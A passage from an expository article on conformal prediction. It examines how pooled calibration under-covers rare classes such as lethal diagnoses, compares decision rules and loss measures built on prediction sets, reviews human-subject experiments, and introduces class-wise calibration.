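A coverage of 0.8% is lower than one would expect even from a model that is poor at detecting failures, probably because the calibrated threshold is very strict. A model that labelled every truck healthy would be right 98.3% of the time, well above the 90% target. Calibration can therefore lower the threshold until the sets omit "healthy" even for some healthy trucks, those with a slightly lower predicted probability of being healthy. If the threshold q were 0.01, for example, a set would include "failure" only when the model gave it a probability of at least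 99%, whereas an ordinary classifier predicts failure at anything above 50%. As a result, sets from pooled calibration can include a rare class less often than the model would predict it without conformal prediction.

In nine of the 15 datasets, the rare label has a prevalence below 10%, so the floor for those datasets is zero at this α. The floor averages about 18% over all 15 datasets, so the measured coverage of 30.5% is much nearer to the worst case than to the target. For credit-card default, which has a prevalence of 22.1%, the floor is 54.8%, and pooled sets covered 57.7% of the defaults.

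Singh and colleagues also assign a cost of 10 to missing a rare case and 1 to a false alarm. Whenever a set doesn't contain exactly one label, the case goes to a human reviewer, and in the main calculation they assume the reviewer is always right. The cost-tuned cutoff in the last row of the table uses no sets. It applies the action threshold to the model's probabilities, treating a case as positive whenever the rare label's probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. This rule caught 80% of the rare cases and cost less than pooled sets with any of the three scores.

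The paper's table and text disagree on the mean costs. The text gives 0.313 for the cost-controlled method and 0.510 for the cost-tuned cutoff when a review costs 0.5. But the table gives 0.340 for the cutoff, whose cost can't depend on the price of a review because it sends no cases to review. The table's 0.021 for the cost-controlled method is also too low to include a review price of 0.5, since reviewing 71.9% of cases at that price would alone add 0.36 to the mean cost.

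The table's costs probably treat review as free. If so, adding 0.5 per review brings the cost-controlled method to about 0.38, plain class-wise calibration to 0.33 and the cutoff to 0.34, so most of the apparent saving disappears. A method that sends nearly three quarters of its cases to an infallible reviewer will make few mistakes, and whether it saves money depends almost entirely on what the reviewer costs. Pooled sets cost more than the cutoff whether or not the table's costs already include review.

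The text and table also contradict each other on isotonic regression. According to the text, it shrinks the sets of random-forest models from 1.42 labels to 1.35 and cuts reviews by 6.8 percentage points. In the table, those sets grow from 1.22 to 1.40 labels and reviews rise from 26.2% to 41.3%. The table also shows larger sets for the other model families, so choosing isotonic regression in the hope of fewer reviews would be unwise.

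The average coverage figures, which are the ones that matter for rare classes, do match between the text and the table. Their main limits are that all the tasks have two labels and none involve images or text.

### Medical images and rare species

The same pattern appears in medical images with more than two labels. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven conditions and built APS sets from the networks' outputs. Overall coverage met the guarantee. But coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the common class, and below it for all six other classes, including melanoma. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a clinic would want the opposite.

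*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that malignant conditions often have the fewest images. The collection of mouth photographs it uses, for example, has 129 pictures of cancer and 2,141 of benign or possibly precancerous lesions.

Uneven coverage across classes also makes overall coverage depend on how common each class is. Suppose a hospital's sets never include the lethal condition and cover 96% of everyone else. At a prevalence of 1%, overall coverage is 95%. If a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition used the same sets, overall coverage would be 77%. Mehrtens and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure by changing the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue in a test set of tissue images, without changing the images themselves. Coverage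 no longer met the guarantee. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exchangeability, but hospitals do differ in how sick their patients are. If every class had the same coverage, a change in proportions alone would not affect overall coverage.

With many classes, a shared threshold can leave hundreds of them with low coverage. Ding and colleagues tested a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species, some with thousands of pictures and others with a handful. Standard prediction sets had an overall coverage of 90.7% and contained only 1.57 species on average, but coverage was below 50% for 421 of the species. Most of the threatened species, which conservationists most want to find, are among those with few pictures. Ding and colleagues also warn that the problem can reinforce itself. If an identification app never suggests a rare species, its users will confirm one of the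 common species it does suggest, and the next model will train on their answers.

The problem isn't always this severe. On a larger collection with 8,142 species of plants and animals, coverage was below 50% for only about 6% of the species, and the average across species was 85%. Nearly all of these species must have a floor of zero, since at most ten can each make up a tenth of the pictures. The floor is only the worst possible coverage for a rare class. Its actual coverage depends on how well the model separates the class from its neighbours and on the average size of the sets, which was 10.9 species here.

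The choice of score also affects the gap between common and rare classes. Liu and colleagues divided the classes in several image collections into a common group and a rare group, each with about half of all cases, and compared four scores at a target of 90%. Coverage was always higher for the common group, by 2 to 5 percentage points with APS and about 5 to 8 with one minus the probability, which is consistent with the better results for APS in Singh and colleagues' benchmark. The differences between groups look mild next to a coverage of 0.8%, partly because a group with half of all cases can't fall below 80% at this α, and partly because a group's average doesn't show how low coverage is for its worst classes.

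A shared threshold can leave a class poorly covered even when that class is no rarer than the others. The classes in the standard ImageNet dataset are about equally common, yet *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that one had only 65.8% coverage under the shared threshold. With 1,000 labels, each class makes up about 0.1% of the cases, so a class that is unusually hard to classify has as little influence on the threshold as a rare disease does.

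Hospitals could check for all of this by reporting coverage separately for each class, but evaluations often leave it out. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested conformal prediction in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of more than 242,000 retinal photographs. At a target of 90%, overall coverage was between 86% and 95% across three eye diseases. They acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate coverage within subgroups, so a clinic can't learn from the published results how often the sets include the disease when the patient has it.

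Checking coverage also requires enough cases of the rare class. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they couldn't demonstrate an improvement in the coverage of the worst class, even when they used the test answers to choose the thresholds. If prediction sets cover 75% of the cases of a lethal condition, a test on ten patients with that condition still has about a 6% chance of showing no misses.

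## Why equal coverage can mean very unequal harm

If two diagnostic systems at a hospital both have 95% coverage, one could still do 200 times as much harm as the other.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a lethal condition and the other 9,900 have mild ones. Leaving the true diagnosis out of the prediction set costs 1 if the condition is mild and 1,000 if it is lethal. Two systems each leave out the true diagnosis for 500 patients.

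| | Mild cases missed | Lethal cases missed | Coverage | Total cost | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 500 | 0 | 95% | 500 | 0.05 |
| Predictor B | 400 | 100 | 95% | 100,400 | 10.04 |

In general, let π_y be the prevalence of class y, m_y its miss rate (one minus its class-conditional coverage) and c_y the cost of missing it. Then

expected miss cost = the sum of π_y × m_y × c_y over all classes.

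For Predictor B, the mild cases contribute 0.99 × (400/9,900) × 1 = 0.04 to the cost per patient, and the lethal cases contribute 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10. Setting every cost to 1 in this sum gives the overall miss rate. From a coverage of 95%, the hospital can work out that the products π_y × m_y add up to 0.05, but not how much each class contributes. In this population, the cost per patient could be anywhere from 0.05 to 10.04.

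A predictor with higher coverage can do more harm than one with lower coverage. If missing a lethal case counts as 1,000 units of harm and missing a mild case counts as 1, a predictor that misses only the 100 lethal cases out of 10,000 has 99% coverage and does 100,000 units of harm. One that misses only 5,000 mild cases has 50% coverage and does 5,000 units of harm.

The truck failures in Singh and colleagues' benchmark are a real example of this. With gradient-boosted models, the pooled sets left out about 169 of the 170 failures in every 10,000 trucks. At 90% coverage of the failures, they would have left out 17. Suppose a missed failure costs 10 and a missed healthy truck costs 1. If the sets made all 1,000 misses that the 90% target allows, shifting 152 of them from failures to healthy trucks would cut the total cost from about 2,520 to 1,150 without changing overall coverage.

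These calculations treat leaving a dissection out of the set as harmful in itself, but a doctor who scans every patient will find the dissections whatever the sets contain. To calculate the expected loss, we also need to know what the doctor does.

### The worst expected loss of an action

Suppose a doctor has a prediction set and knows that it contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. She also knows the loss of each action under each diagnosis, but not how likely the individual diagnoses are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, worked out how high the expected loss of an action could be, given only this information. Write in(a) for the worst loss of action a over the diagnoses in the set, and out(a) for its worst loss over the diagnoses outside. The highest possible expected loss is

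in(a) + α × max(0, out(a) − in(a)).

This is the worst loss inside the set, plus α times any excess of the worst loss outside.

To prove it, let t be the probability that the true diagnosis is in the set. The diagnoses in the set add at most t × in(a) to the expected loss, and the others add at most (1 − t) × out(a). The sum of these two bounds is linear in t, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed range, 1 − α to 1. If out(a) is larger than in(a), the maximum is at t = 1 − α and equals (1 − α) × in(a) + α × out(a), which is the formula above. Otherwise it is at t = 1 and equals in(a).

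The expected loss can reach this limit. If some diagnosis outside the set is worse than every diagnosis in it, the loss reaches the limit when the worst diagnosis in the set has probability 1 − α and the worst one outside has probability α. If nothing outside is worse, it does so when the worst diagnosis in the set is certain. The coverage condition holds in both cases, so no lower limit would be correct.

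Wang and Dobriban derive their decision rule by assuming individual coverage, which means coverage of at least 1 − α for every patient x. This is stronger than the marginal coverage that conformal prediction guarantees, and they call it an idealisation. They then apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage and rely on experiments to show that decisions improve.

The gap between the two kinds of coverage could matter a lot for some patients. Suppose the sets omit the truth for 20% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones, and one patient in six is a hard case. Overall coverage is then 95%. If an action has no loss inside the set and a loss of 100 outside it, the formula with α = 0.05 gives a worst expected loss of 5, but the expected loss for a hard case could be 20.

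### A chest X-ray with one label in the set

Wang and Dobriban's experiments include chest X-rays with four labels and four possible actions. They took a loss matrix from Kiyani and colleagues and, for a higher-stakes version, multiplied the losses of severe mismatches by ten:

| True label | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
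| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the prediction set for a patient is {Normal}. The formula gives these scores:

| Action | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 100α |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 70 | 8 + 62α |
| Quarantine | 8 | 70 | 8 + 62α |
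| Additional testing | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Antibiotics and quarantine always score worse than testing, so the choice is between testing and no action. At 95% coverage, no action scores 5 and is the better choice. At 90% coverage, it scores 10 and the doctor should order more tests. The choice flips at α = 0.06. With the original losses, where missing a disease has a loss of at most 10, no action scores 10α and the choice would not flip until α = 0.6.

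A rule based only on the labels in the set compares losses of 0, 8, 8 and 6, and chooses to take no action at every α. It would make the same choice even if the loss from missing a pneumonia were a million.

The two approaches can also disagree at 95% coverage. Suppose the set is {Pneumonia}. Antibiotics have a loss of 0 if the true diagnosis is in the set and up to 70 if it isn't, so they score 70α. Testing scores 3 + 3α. Testing is better at α = 0.05, with a score of 3.15 against 3.5 for antibiotics, but the rule based only on the set always gives antibiotics.

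The formula can be too cautious, though, because it assigns all of α to the worst diagnosis outside the set. For a very clear X-ray, the true probabilities might be 99.9% normal and 0.1% pneumonia. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with about 6 for testing. But at 90% coverage the formula still favours testing, because a doctor who sees only the set cannot rule out a 10% chance of disease.

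### Quantiles and means

The max-min rule picks the action whose worst outcome over the labels in the set is best. It is the right rule for a different aim, limiting the loss with high probability. When the true diagnosis is in the set, the loss of action a can't exceed in(a), its largest loss over the labels in the set. The doctor can therefore promise a loss of at most in(a) with probability at least 1 − α. This promise is about a quantile of the loss, called value at risk in finance. Kiyani and colleagues proved that when α is below one half and the decision maker knows only that the sets have marginal coverage, the max-min rule is the best worst-case rule for this kind of promise.

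With the set {Normal}, a doctor who does nothing can promise a loss of 0 with 95% probability. No promise could be better, but this one puts no limit on the loss in the other 5% of cases. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, makes the general point that value at risk limits how often failures occur, but not how severe they are.

Predictors A and B from the start of this section each have a loss of zero for 9,500 of 10,000 patients, so the 95% quantile of the loss is zero for both. It would still be zero if the loss for a missed lethal case were a million instead of a thousand. The mean loss, however, is 0.05 for A and 10.04 for B.

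Kiyani and colleagues call decision makers who care about this quantile risk-averse. The term can be confusing, because these decision makers give up some average benefit only to avoid bad outcomes that are common enough to affect the quantile. A doctor who follows the max-min rule guards against diseases in the set but ignores any disease outside it, even a worse one.

A quantile is the right measure when all that matters is whether the loss stays under some limit. A clinic that has to see 95% of its patients within four hours can reasonably plan for the 95% quantile of waiting time, because a seven-hour wait counts against its target no more than a five-hour wait. A quantile is also useful when nobody can say how large the worst losses are, because the guarantee doesn't depend on their size.

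The mean loss is the right thing to minimize if losses add up over many cases. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, the total loss is 10,000 times the mean, and each missed dissection adds to it, however rare dissections are. For most questions about how to set up a diagnostic system, the mean seems to better reflect what the hospital cares about. But calculating it requires putting a number on the harm from each kind of error, and the result can depend heavily on small probabilities that are hard to estimate.

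For people who want more protection against disasters than the mean gives, Simeone suggests the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst α share of cases. Over the worst 5% of patients, the average loss is 1 for Predictor A and 200.8 for Predictor B.

A guarantee about a quantile of the loss also bounds the mean if losses have a ceiling. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, consider someone who can always fall back on a safe action with a known loss C, and who takes a recommended action only if the guaranteed limit on its loss is at most C. If no loss can exceed 1, the expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C), because the loss is at most C when that limit holds and at most 1 when it fails, which happens with probability at most α. This result requires only marginal coverage.

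If the highest possible loss is M instead of 1, the limit is C + α(M − C). In the X-ray example, testing leads to a loss of at most 6 and the highest possible loss is 100, so at 95% coverage the limit is 6 + 0.05 × 94 = 10.7. Always testing would guarantee a loss of at most 6. If the highest possible loss were 10,000, the limit would be about 506, and if losses had no maximum, there would be no limit. For losses with no maximum, Andrews and Chen instead bound the average ratio of the actual loss to the stated limit, which accounts for how far the loss exceeds that limit.

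### Leaving the costs to the decision stage

A defender of standard conformal prediction could accept all of this and deny that it is an objection. They could argue that coverage describes how uncertain a prediction is, and that the harm from errors should be weighed later, when someone decides what to do. Keeping the two apart is useful because the people who build a model rarely know what each of its users stands to lose. An emergency department, a family doctor and a medical researcher might all use the same chest-pain model but weigh its errors differently, and those weights would change if a better treatment came along. Prediction sets built around the emergency department's weights might be of little use to the researcher.

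A theorem supports this defence. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, show that for any decision rule and any loss function, the actual loss exceeds the worst loss over a valid prediction set with probability at most α. All users can rely on the same set, because each user's worst loss over it is a limit that holds whenever the set contains the truth. Andrews and Chen prove a kind of converse for confidence sets, which statisticians use for unknown quantities. Whenever a decision comes with such a limit, some confidence set gives a decision whose limit is at least as good, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

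The best prediction set depends on the decision maker's losses. Simeone proves that a decision maker with a quantile aim loses nothing by relying on a set if that set is chosen to suit their own losses. Other valid sets still give a true guarantee, but it may be weaker, so even these decision makers can do worse with sets that don't account for their losses.

For users who care about the mean, the loss can be much larger. Suppose two patients with chest pain both get the set {muscle strain, reflux, angina}, but one has a 3% chance of a dissection and the other has a 0.001% chance. If missing a dissection is 1,000 times as bad as a needless scan, as before, a scan is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.1%, so the doctor should scan only the first patient. A doctor who sees only the set has to treat them alike, even if she has carefully worked out how bad each error is.

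Knowing the cutoff doesn't help the doctor much. If the sets list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%, the doctor can infer that the model gives dissection less than 8%, but that is true of both patients.

She could do better by keeping records of what happened to earlier patients with the same set. Hullman and colleagues use a similar benchmark, an ideal decision maker who knows how often each diagnosis occurs with each possible set but doesn't see the patient's features. They point out that this decision maker can never do better than one who knows how the features relate to the diagnoses.

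The difference can be large. Suppose that among patients with this set, 1% have the 3% chance of dissection and 99% have the 0.001% chance. The records would show dissections in about 0.03% of them, which is below the threshold for a scan, so the doctor would send everyone home:

| Policy for patients with this set | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Scan everyone | 1.00 |
| Scan no one | 0.31 |
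| Scan only those with a 3% chance | 0.02 |

The best policy that uses only the set causes about 16 times as much harm as the policy that uses the probabilities. Records of past cases also become unreliable as the number of labels grows. Four diagnoses allow 16 sets, but 20 allow more than a million, most of which would never have occurred before.

If the doctor also sees the model's probabilities, she can recover what the set left out. She compares 3% with 0.1% and orders the scan. The defender's division of labour then works, even for users with quite different costs, but it depends on the probabilities and not, as the defender claims, on the set.

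This requires good probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, among all cases with the same predicted probabilities, each diagnosis occurs as often as predicted. Simeone presents a proof that acting as though calibrated probabilities were true gives the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses only those probabilities. Full calibration is very hard to achieve with many labels, but a weaker property called decision calibration can be enough. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), one predictor can have this property for many users at once, and each user then gets the best possible worst-case result by acting as though its probabilities were true.

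Coverage holds even when the model's probabilities are bad, which is still a fair point in conformal prediction's defense. Bad probabilities can also be hard to notice. Simeone explains that the most common measure of calibration checks only the probability of the most likely class, so a model could do well on it and still give dissection a probability of 3% when the right figure is 0.03%. Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gives every patient the same probabilities, equal to each diagnosis's overall frequency, is perfectly calibrated but can't pick out the patient who needs a scan.

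Koning and van Meer propose fuzzy prediction sets, which fall between a bare set and a full list of probabilities. Each label gets a number measuring the strength of the evidence against it. A value of 20 corresponds to leaving the label out at α = 5% (1/20), and a value of 1,000 to leaving it out at α = 0.1%. A doctor could dismiss shingles at 20 but keep dissection in mind until the evidence against it reached 1,000. Like ordinary conformal prediction, the method does not require accurate probabilities. It guarantees that the evidence against the true label is at most 1 on average.

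But this average covers all cases, so, like marginal coverage, it can hide poor results for a rare class. If a condition has a prevalence of 1%, the evidence against it could average 100 among the patients who have it without breaking the guarantee. A doctor who dismisses a label once the evidence against it reaches 20 might then miss all of these patients. If she waits until the evidence reaches 1,000, she will dismiss the condition in at most a tenth of them.

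## How people and automated systems act on a prediction set

Leaving a diagnosis out of a prediction set harms a patient only if a person or a computer then acts as though the patient doesn't have it. In automated triage, this can happen without a doctor looking at the case.

### Release, flag or defer

The triage rule that Li and colleagues audited uses a model with two labels, which in a hospital might be "condition" and "no condition". If the prediction set contains only "no condition", the system releases the patient without human review. If it contains only "condition", the system flags the patient. If it contains both labels or neither, a human decides.

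Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a lethal condition, the target is 95% coverage, and calibration has produced a strict threshold that admits a label only when its probability is at least 95%. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Prediction set | What happens | Patients without the condition | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| {no condition} | Release | 9,500 | 60 |
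| {condition} | Flag | 0 | 5 |
| Both labels | Human review | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | Human review | 400 | 35 |

The sets contain the true label for 9,505 patients, so coverage is just over 95%. But they omit the condition for 95 of the 100 patients who have it. Of these 95, 35 have an empty set and are still seen by a human, while the other 60 are sent home. Because a missed condition can lead to either outcome, Li and colleagues report the coverage of sick patients and the share of them sent home as separate figures.

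Of the 1% of patients who have the condition, 60% are sent home. They make up only 0.6% of the released group, which makes the group look fairly safe. But that rate is above the 0.1% action threshold from the dissection example, so it would be better to scan everyone in the group than to release them all.

When there are only two labels, dropping the dangerous one from a set that contained both turns a case that needs a doctor into one that doesn't. People also reasonably take a shorter set as a sign of high confidence, and often they are right. But in this example, a patient with a 4.9% chance of the condition gets the same set, {no condition}, as a patient with a 0.001% chance. The output doesn't show how close the dropped label came to the cutoff.

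Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* warns that a model with good average accuracy can still make many of its errors on the patients selected for action. The lab's method, StratCP, limits the share of wrong calls among the patients it selects for immediate action and produces prediction sets for the rest. Limiting that share is sensible when the action is a risky treatment. It wouldn't be enough by itself for releases, since only 0.6% of the releases in the example are wrong.

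A hospital could instead test how often its system takes a harmful action on severe cases, but it needs enough of those cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) turns prediction sets into clinical actions and tests whether severe errors stay below a limit. It could certify a limit of 5% on a COVID-19 dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, but it couldn't certify 1% in any of its three imaging settings, because there were too few severe cases even with no observed errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a hospital would have to test at least 299 severe cases to bring the chance of seeing no errors below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, 59 cases would be enough. Testing several claims at once, as the paper does, raises these numbers.

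### What a doctor can infer from a set

Giving a prediction set to a doctor may not be safer than letting software act on it. Hullman and colleagues argue that it isn't clear how a doctor should use the set. It doesn't show which of its members are more credible. It also doesn't determine a single best action for someone who wants the lowest average loss, which calibrated probabilities can do.

For example, a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions remotely might send a patient directly to a specialist, instead of to a primary care doctor first, if the model gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly condition. A prediction set alone doesn't include that probability.

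Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a prediction set, and two of them lead to opposite decisions for the patient with chest pain. The patient's set is {muscle strain, reflux, angina}, and dissection is the only diagnosis left out. One doctor takes 95% coverage to mean that the listed diagnoses have a total probability of 95%, so she gives dissection the remaining 5% and orders a scan. Another doctor treats the listed diagnoses as equally likely and rules out dissection, so he sends the patient home.

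The first doctor happens to make the right decision here, but she would also scan every other patient with the same prediction set, however unlikely a dissection was.

The best argument for keeping a doctor involved is that she may know things the model doesn't. If the patient describes a tearing pain, she can think of aortic dissection even if the prediction set omits it. But Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who fully understood how the patient's features relate to the diagnoses would learn nothing from a set. A set can help only people with incomplete knowledge, and they are probably also less likely to notice that a diagnosis is missing.

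### Interviews with clinicians

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues provide early evidence about what clinicians want. They interviewed a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow from one large hospital system, with 5 to 20 years of experience in medical imaging.

Lu and colleagues drew two uses for prediction sets from these conversations. The first was ruling out a critical condition. Before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, for example, doctors order a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain, which the drug would make worse. A tool for this purpose has to catch nearly every bleed, even if that means more false alarms. The second was ruling in critical conditions in a crowded emergency department, so that patients who need urgent care get it and healthier ones can leave. One clinician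 imagined an algorithm identifying 3 of a doctor's 20 patients as very unlikely to have any abnormality. The doctor might then discharge them after a quick look, without waiting for the radiologist. This is close to the release rule, and it would be dangerous if the sets for those three patients had left out a rare condition.

The radiologist also didn't want to see percentages ("Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%") and preferred a few categories, such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". Busy people might well prefer this, but it would take away the numbers a doctor needs to weigh a small risk.

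Four interviews can suggest uses for prediction sets but can't show how clinicians would act on them. The experiment that followed also measured something different from what the clinicians had described. Lu and colleagues tested sets on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. Their test for ruling out used only patients without a malignancy and counted a set as correct if it listed none of the 11. A method that never listed any cancer would get a perfect score on this test, but it would fail their test for ruling in, which used only malignant cases and required the set to include the true condition.

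### Experiments with prediction sets

Several large experiments have found that prediction sets help people classify things more accurately. The largest, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier. One version of the system made people choose from the prediction set, and another let them answer "Other" and pick a label outside it.

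People did better when they had to choose from the set, at every α value that gave competitive results. This suggests that, on average, people who went outside the set did so in the wrong cases. But a person who must choose from the set is always wrong when it omits the true label. If the sets include the true label for only 30% of a class's cases, people can be right on at most 30% of them. Ding and colleagues make a similar assumption when they simulate an expert who picks the true label whenever the set contains it and is otherwise wrong. This expert's accuracy on each class equals that class's coverage, which would be 0.8% for the truck failures in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues.

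Restricting people's choices can also make them fail at cases they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep the frequency of such failures below a chosen limit. Using data from two human studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding these failures. Because the limit is on frequency, a failure on a lethal case counts the same as one on a mild case.

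In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial that assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, or identifying what kind of thing a name refers to. Within each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The conformal sets had about the same coverage as the top-three lists but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty.

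On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. The benefit was largest when the set had one label. Longer sets helped less. When Cresswell and colleagues raised the average set size on the emotion task from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Adding dangerous diagnoses to a set could therefore make doctors somewhat less accurate overall, though it might still be worth doing.

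People also chose answers from the conformal sets about as often as the sets contained the correct answer, between 92% and 99% of the time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they chose answers outside the set when the correct answer was missing from it. In the object task, people with the model's sets tended to do worse than people working alone on the classes the model recognised poorly, which were bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and phones. On two of the three tasks, the model's single best guess was more accurate than people were with any of the lists.

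*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found smaller gains. In the study, 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the photographs had heavy artificial blur, frost or snow. Average accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the model's top label, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal sets, so most of the gain came from having any predictions at all.

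Conformal sets helped people most on corrupted images that were hard for the model. When the sets for these images averaged about 30 labels, accuracy was 45% with sets, 36% with the top ten labels and 17% with only the top label. When the sets had about 91 labels, people with sets did no better than people who saw no predictions. On easy corrupted images, people with sets were less accurate than people who saw only the top label (80% against 90%).

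Zhang and colleagues also found that people rarely chose labels outside the sets. For uncorrupted photographs, 90% of the participants who had sets took all their answers from them, compared with 39% of those who saw only the top label. If doctors behave similarly, many would miss a diagnosis that the set left out. People can also miss the right answer when the set includes it. When participants with sets mislabelled an uncorrupted photograph, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

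### Accuracy when every mistake costs the same

None of these experiments counted some mistakes as worse than others. Zhang and colleagues paid the same $0.25 for every correct label. Cresswell and colleagues also paid a bonus for correct answers, and they used equal numbers of cases from each class, so no class was rare. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez aimed for the highest average accuracy. These choices were reasonable for testing whether people can use prediction sets at all, but the results don't show whether the sets would reduce harm in a hospital.

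Suppose doctors diagnose 8,000 of 10,000 patients correctly without prediction sets and 8,500 with them, but correct diagnoses among the 100 patients with a lethal condition fall from 70 to 20. The five-point rise in overall accuracy would look like a success in any of these experiments. If missing a lethal case causes 1,000 units of harm and missing any other case causes 1, the doctors have avoided 550 units of harm and caused 50,000. Hullman and colleagues criticise accuracy as a measure of decisions partly for this reason.

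Doctors might not behave like the participants in these experiments. They learn to consider the worst possibility as well as the most likely one, and a doctor who fears missing a dissection might check for it even when it isn't in the prediction set. This is plausible, but these experiments can't confirm it because they used members of the public and everyday images or text. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists randomised trials with radiologists as a next step. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) had people compare two kinds of set, but they were the paper's own authors, and they said which sets they preferred rather than using them to make decisions.

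It is better to report separate figures for the dangerous conditions. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) compared clinicians' assessments before and after they saw a card from an AI system. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. When the card gave a provisional category but no alert, the share of precancerous or malignant lesions that clinicians caught rose from 53.9% to 75.0%. Specificity (the share of other cases they correctly cleared) fell from 90.6% to 88.1%. A hospital can weigh these two changes by how harmful it considers each kind of error. Of 800 assessments, 99 went from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong.

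### Common misreadings of "95% coverage"

Even a doctor who weighs costs carefully can make mistakes by misunderstanding the guarantee. Jessica lists several misconceptions she found in medical papers, and other work contains related ones.

- "This patient's set has a 95% chance of containing the true diagnosis." The 95% is an average, and the chance for a given patient can be much lower. Hullman and colleagues compare this to the common mistake of applying a confidence level to one particular confidence interval. It is an easy mistake to make: in the emotion task, the screen that Cresswell and colleagues used said, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. They also caution that coverage may differ for cases with large sets.
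- "The sets will list the disease for 95% of the patients who have it." That would be class-conditional coverage, which pooled calibration doesn't guarantee.
- "When the model's best guess is wrong, the set will still contain the right answer." Coverage is usually lower in exactly these cases. If the best guess is right for 80% of patients and always in the set, 95% overall coverage means that the set contains the truth for only 75% of the patients whose best guess is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, describes 79.7% of misclassified samples as "rescued" because the set contained the correct label. For the other 20.3%, it didn't.
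- "A high nonconformity score means that the patient is unlike the training data." The score concerns one candidate label, not the patient as a whole. A model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar patient and give the wrong label a low score, so the score doesn't protect against a change in the patient population.
- "Newer methods keep their coverage when the population changes, without further assumptions." Some methods do handle certain changes, but Jessica points out that the user still has to choose which kinds of change to guard against.
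- "A set of AI-written radiology reports with 95% coverage contains a clinically sound report 95% of the time." This depends on what counts as an acceptable report. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) explains that automatic checks against a reference report can penalise a correct finding that the reference omitted, and that they treat discrepancies alike whatever their clinical consequences.
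- "Conformal prediction can only guarantee average coverage over all patients." Sceptics sometimes make this mistake, which overlooks class-wise calibration and methods that guarantee coverage for chosen groups of patients.

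## Setting a separate threshold for each class

If a shared threshold leaves a lethal condition uncovered, the obvious fix is to give that condition its own threshold. Class-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, does this for every class. It can work well with enough data. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, for example, it raised average coverage of the rare class to the target. But a hospital that uses it still has to decide how often the sets may miss each condition, and needs labelled cases of every condition, including rare ones.

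### How class-wise calibration works

Only the calibration step changes.

1. Sort the calibration cases into groups by their true label.
2. For each class k, choose a miscoverage level α_k, the share of that class's cases in which the set may omit it.
3. Within class k, take the ⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − α_k)⌉-th smallest score, where n_k is the number of calibration cases in the class. This is the class's threshold, q_k.
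4. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate label and compare it with that label's own threshold. The set includes label k if its score is at most q_k.

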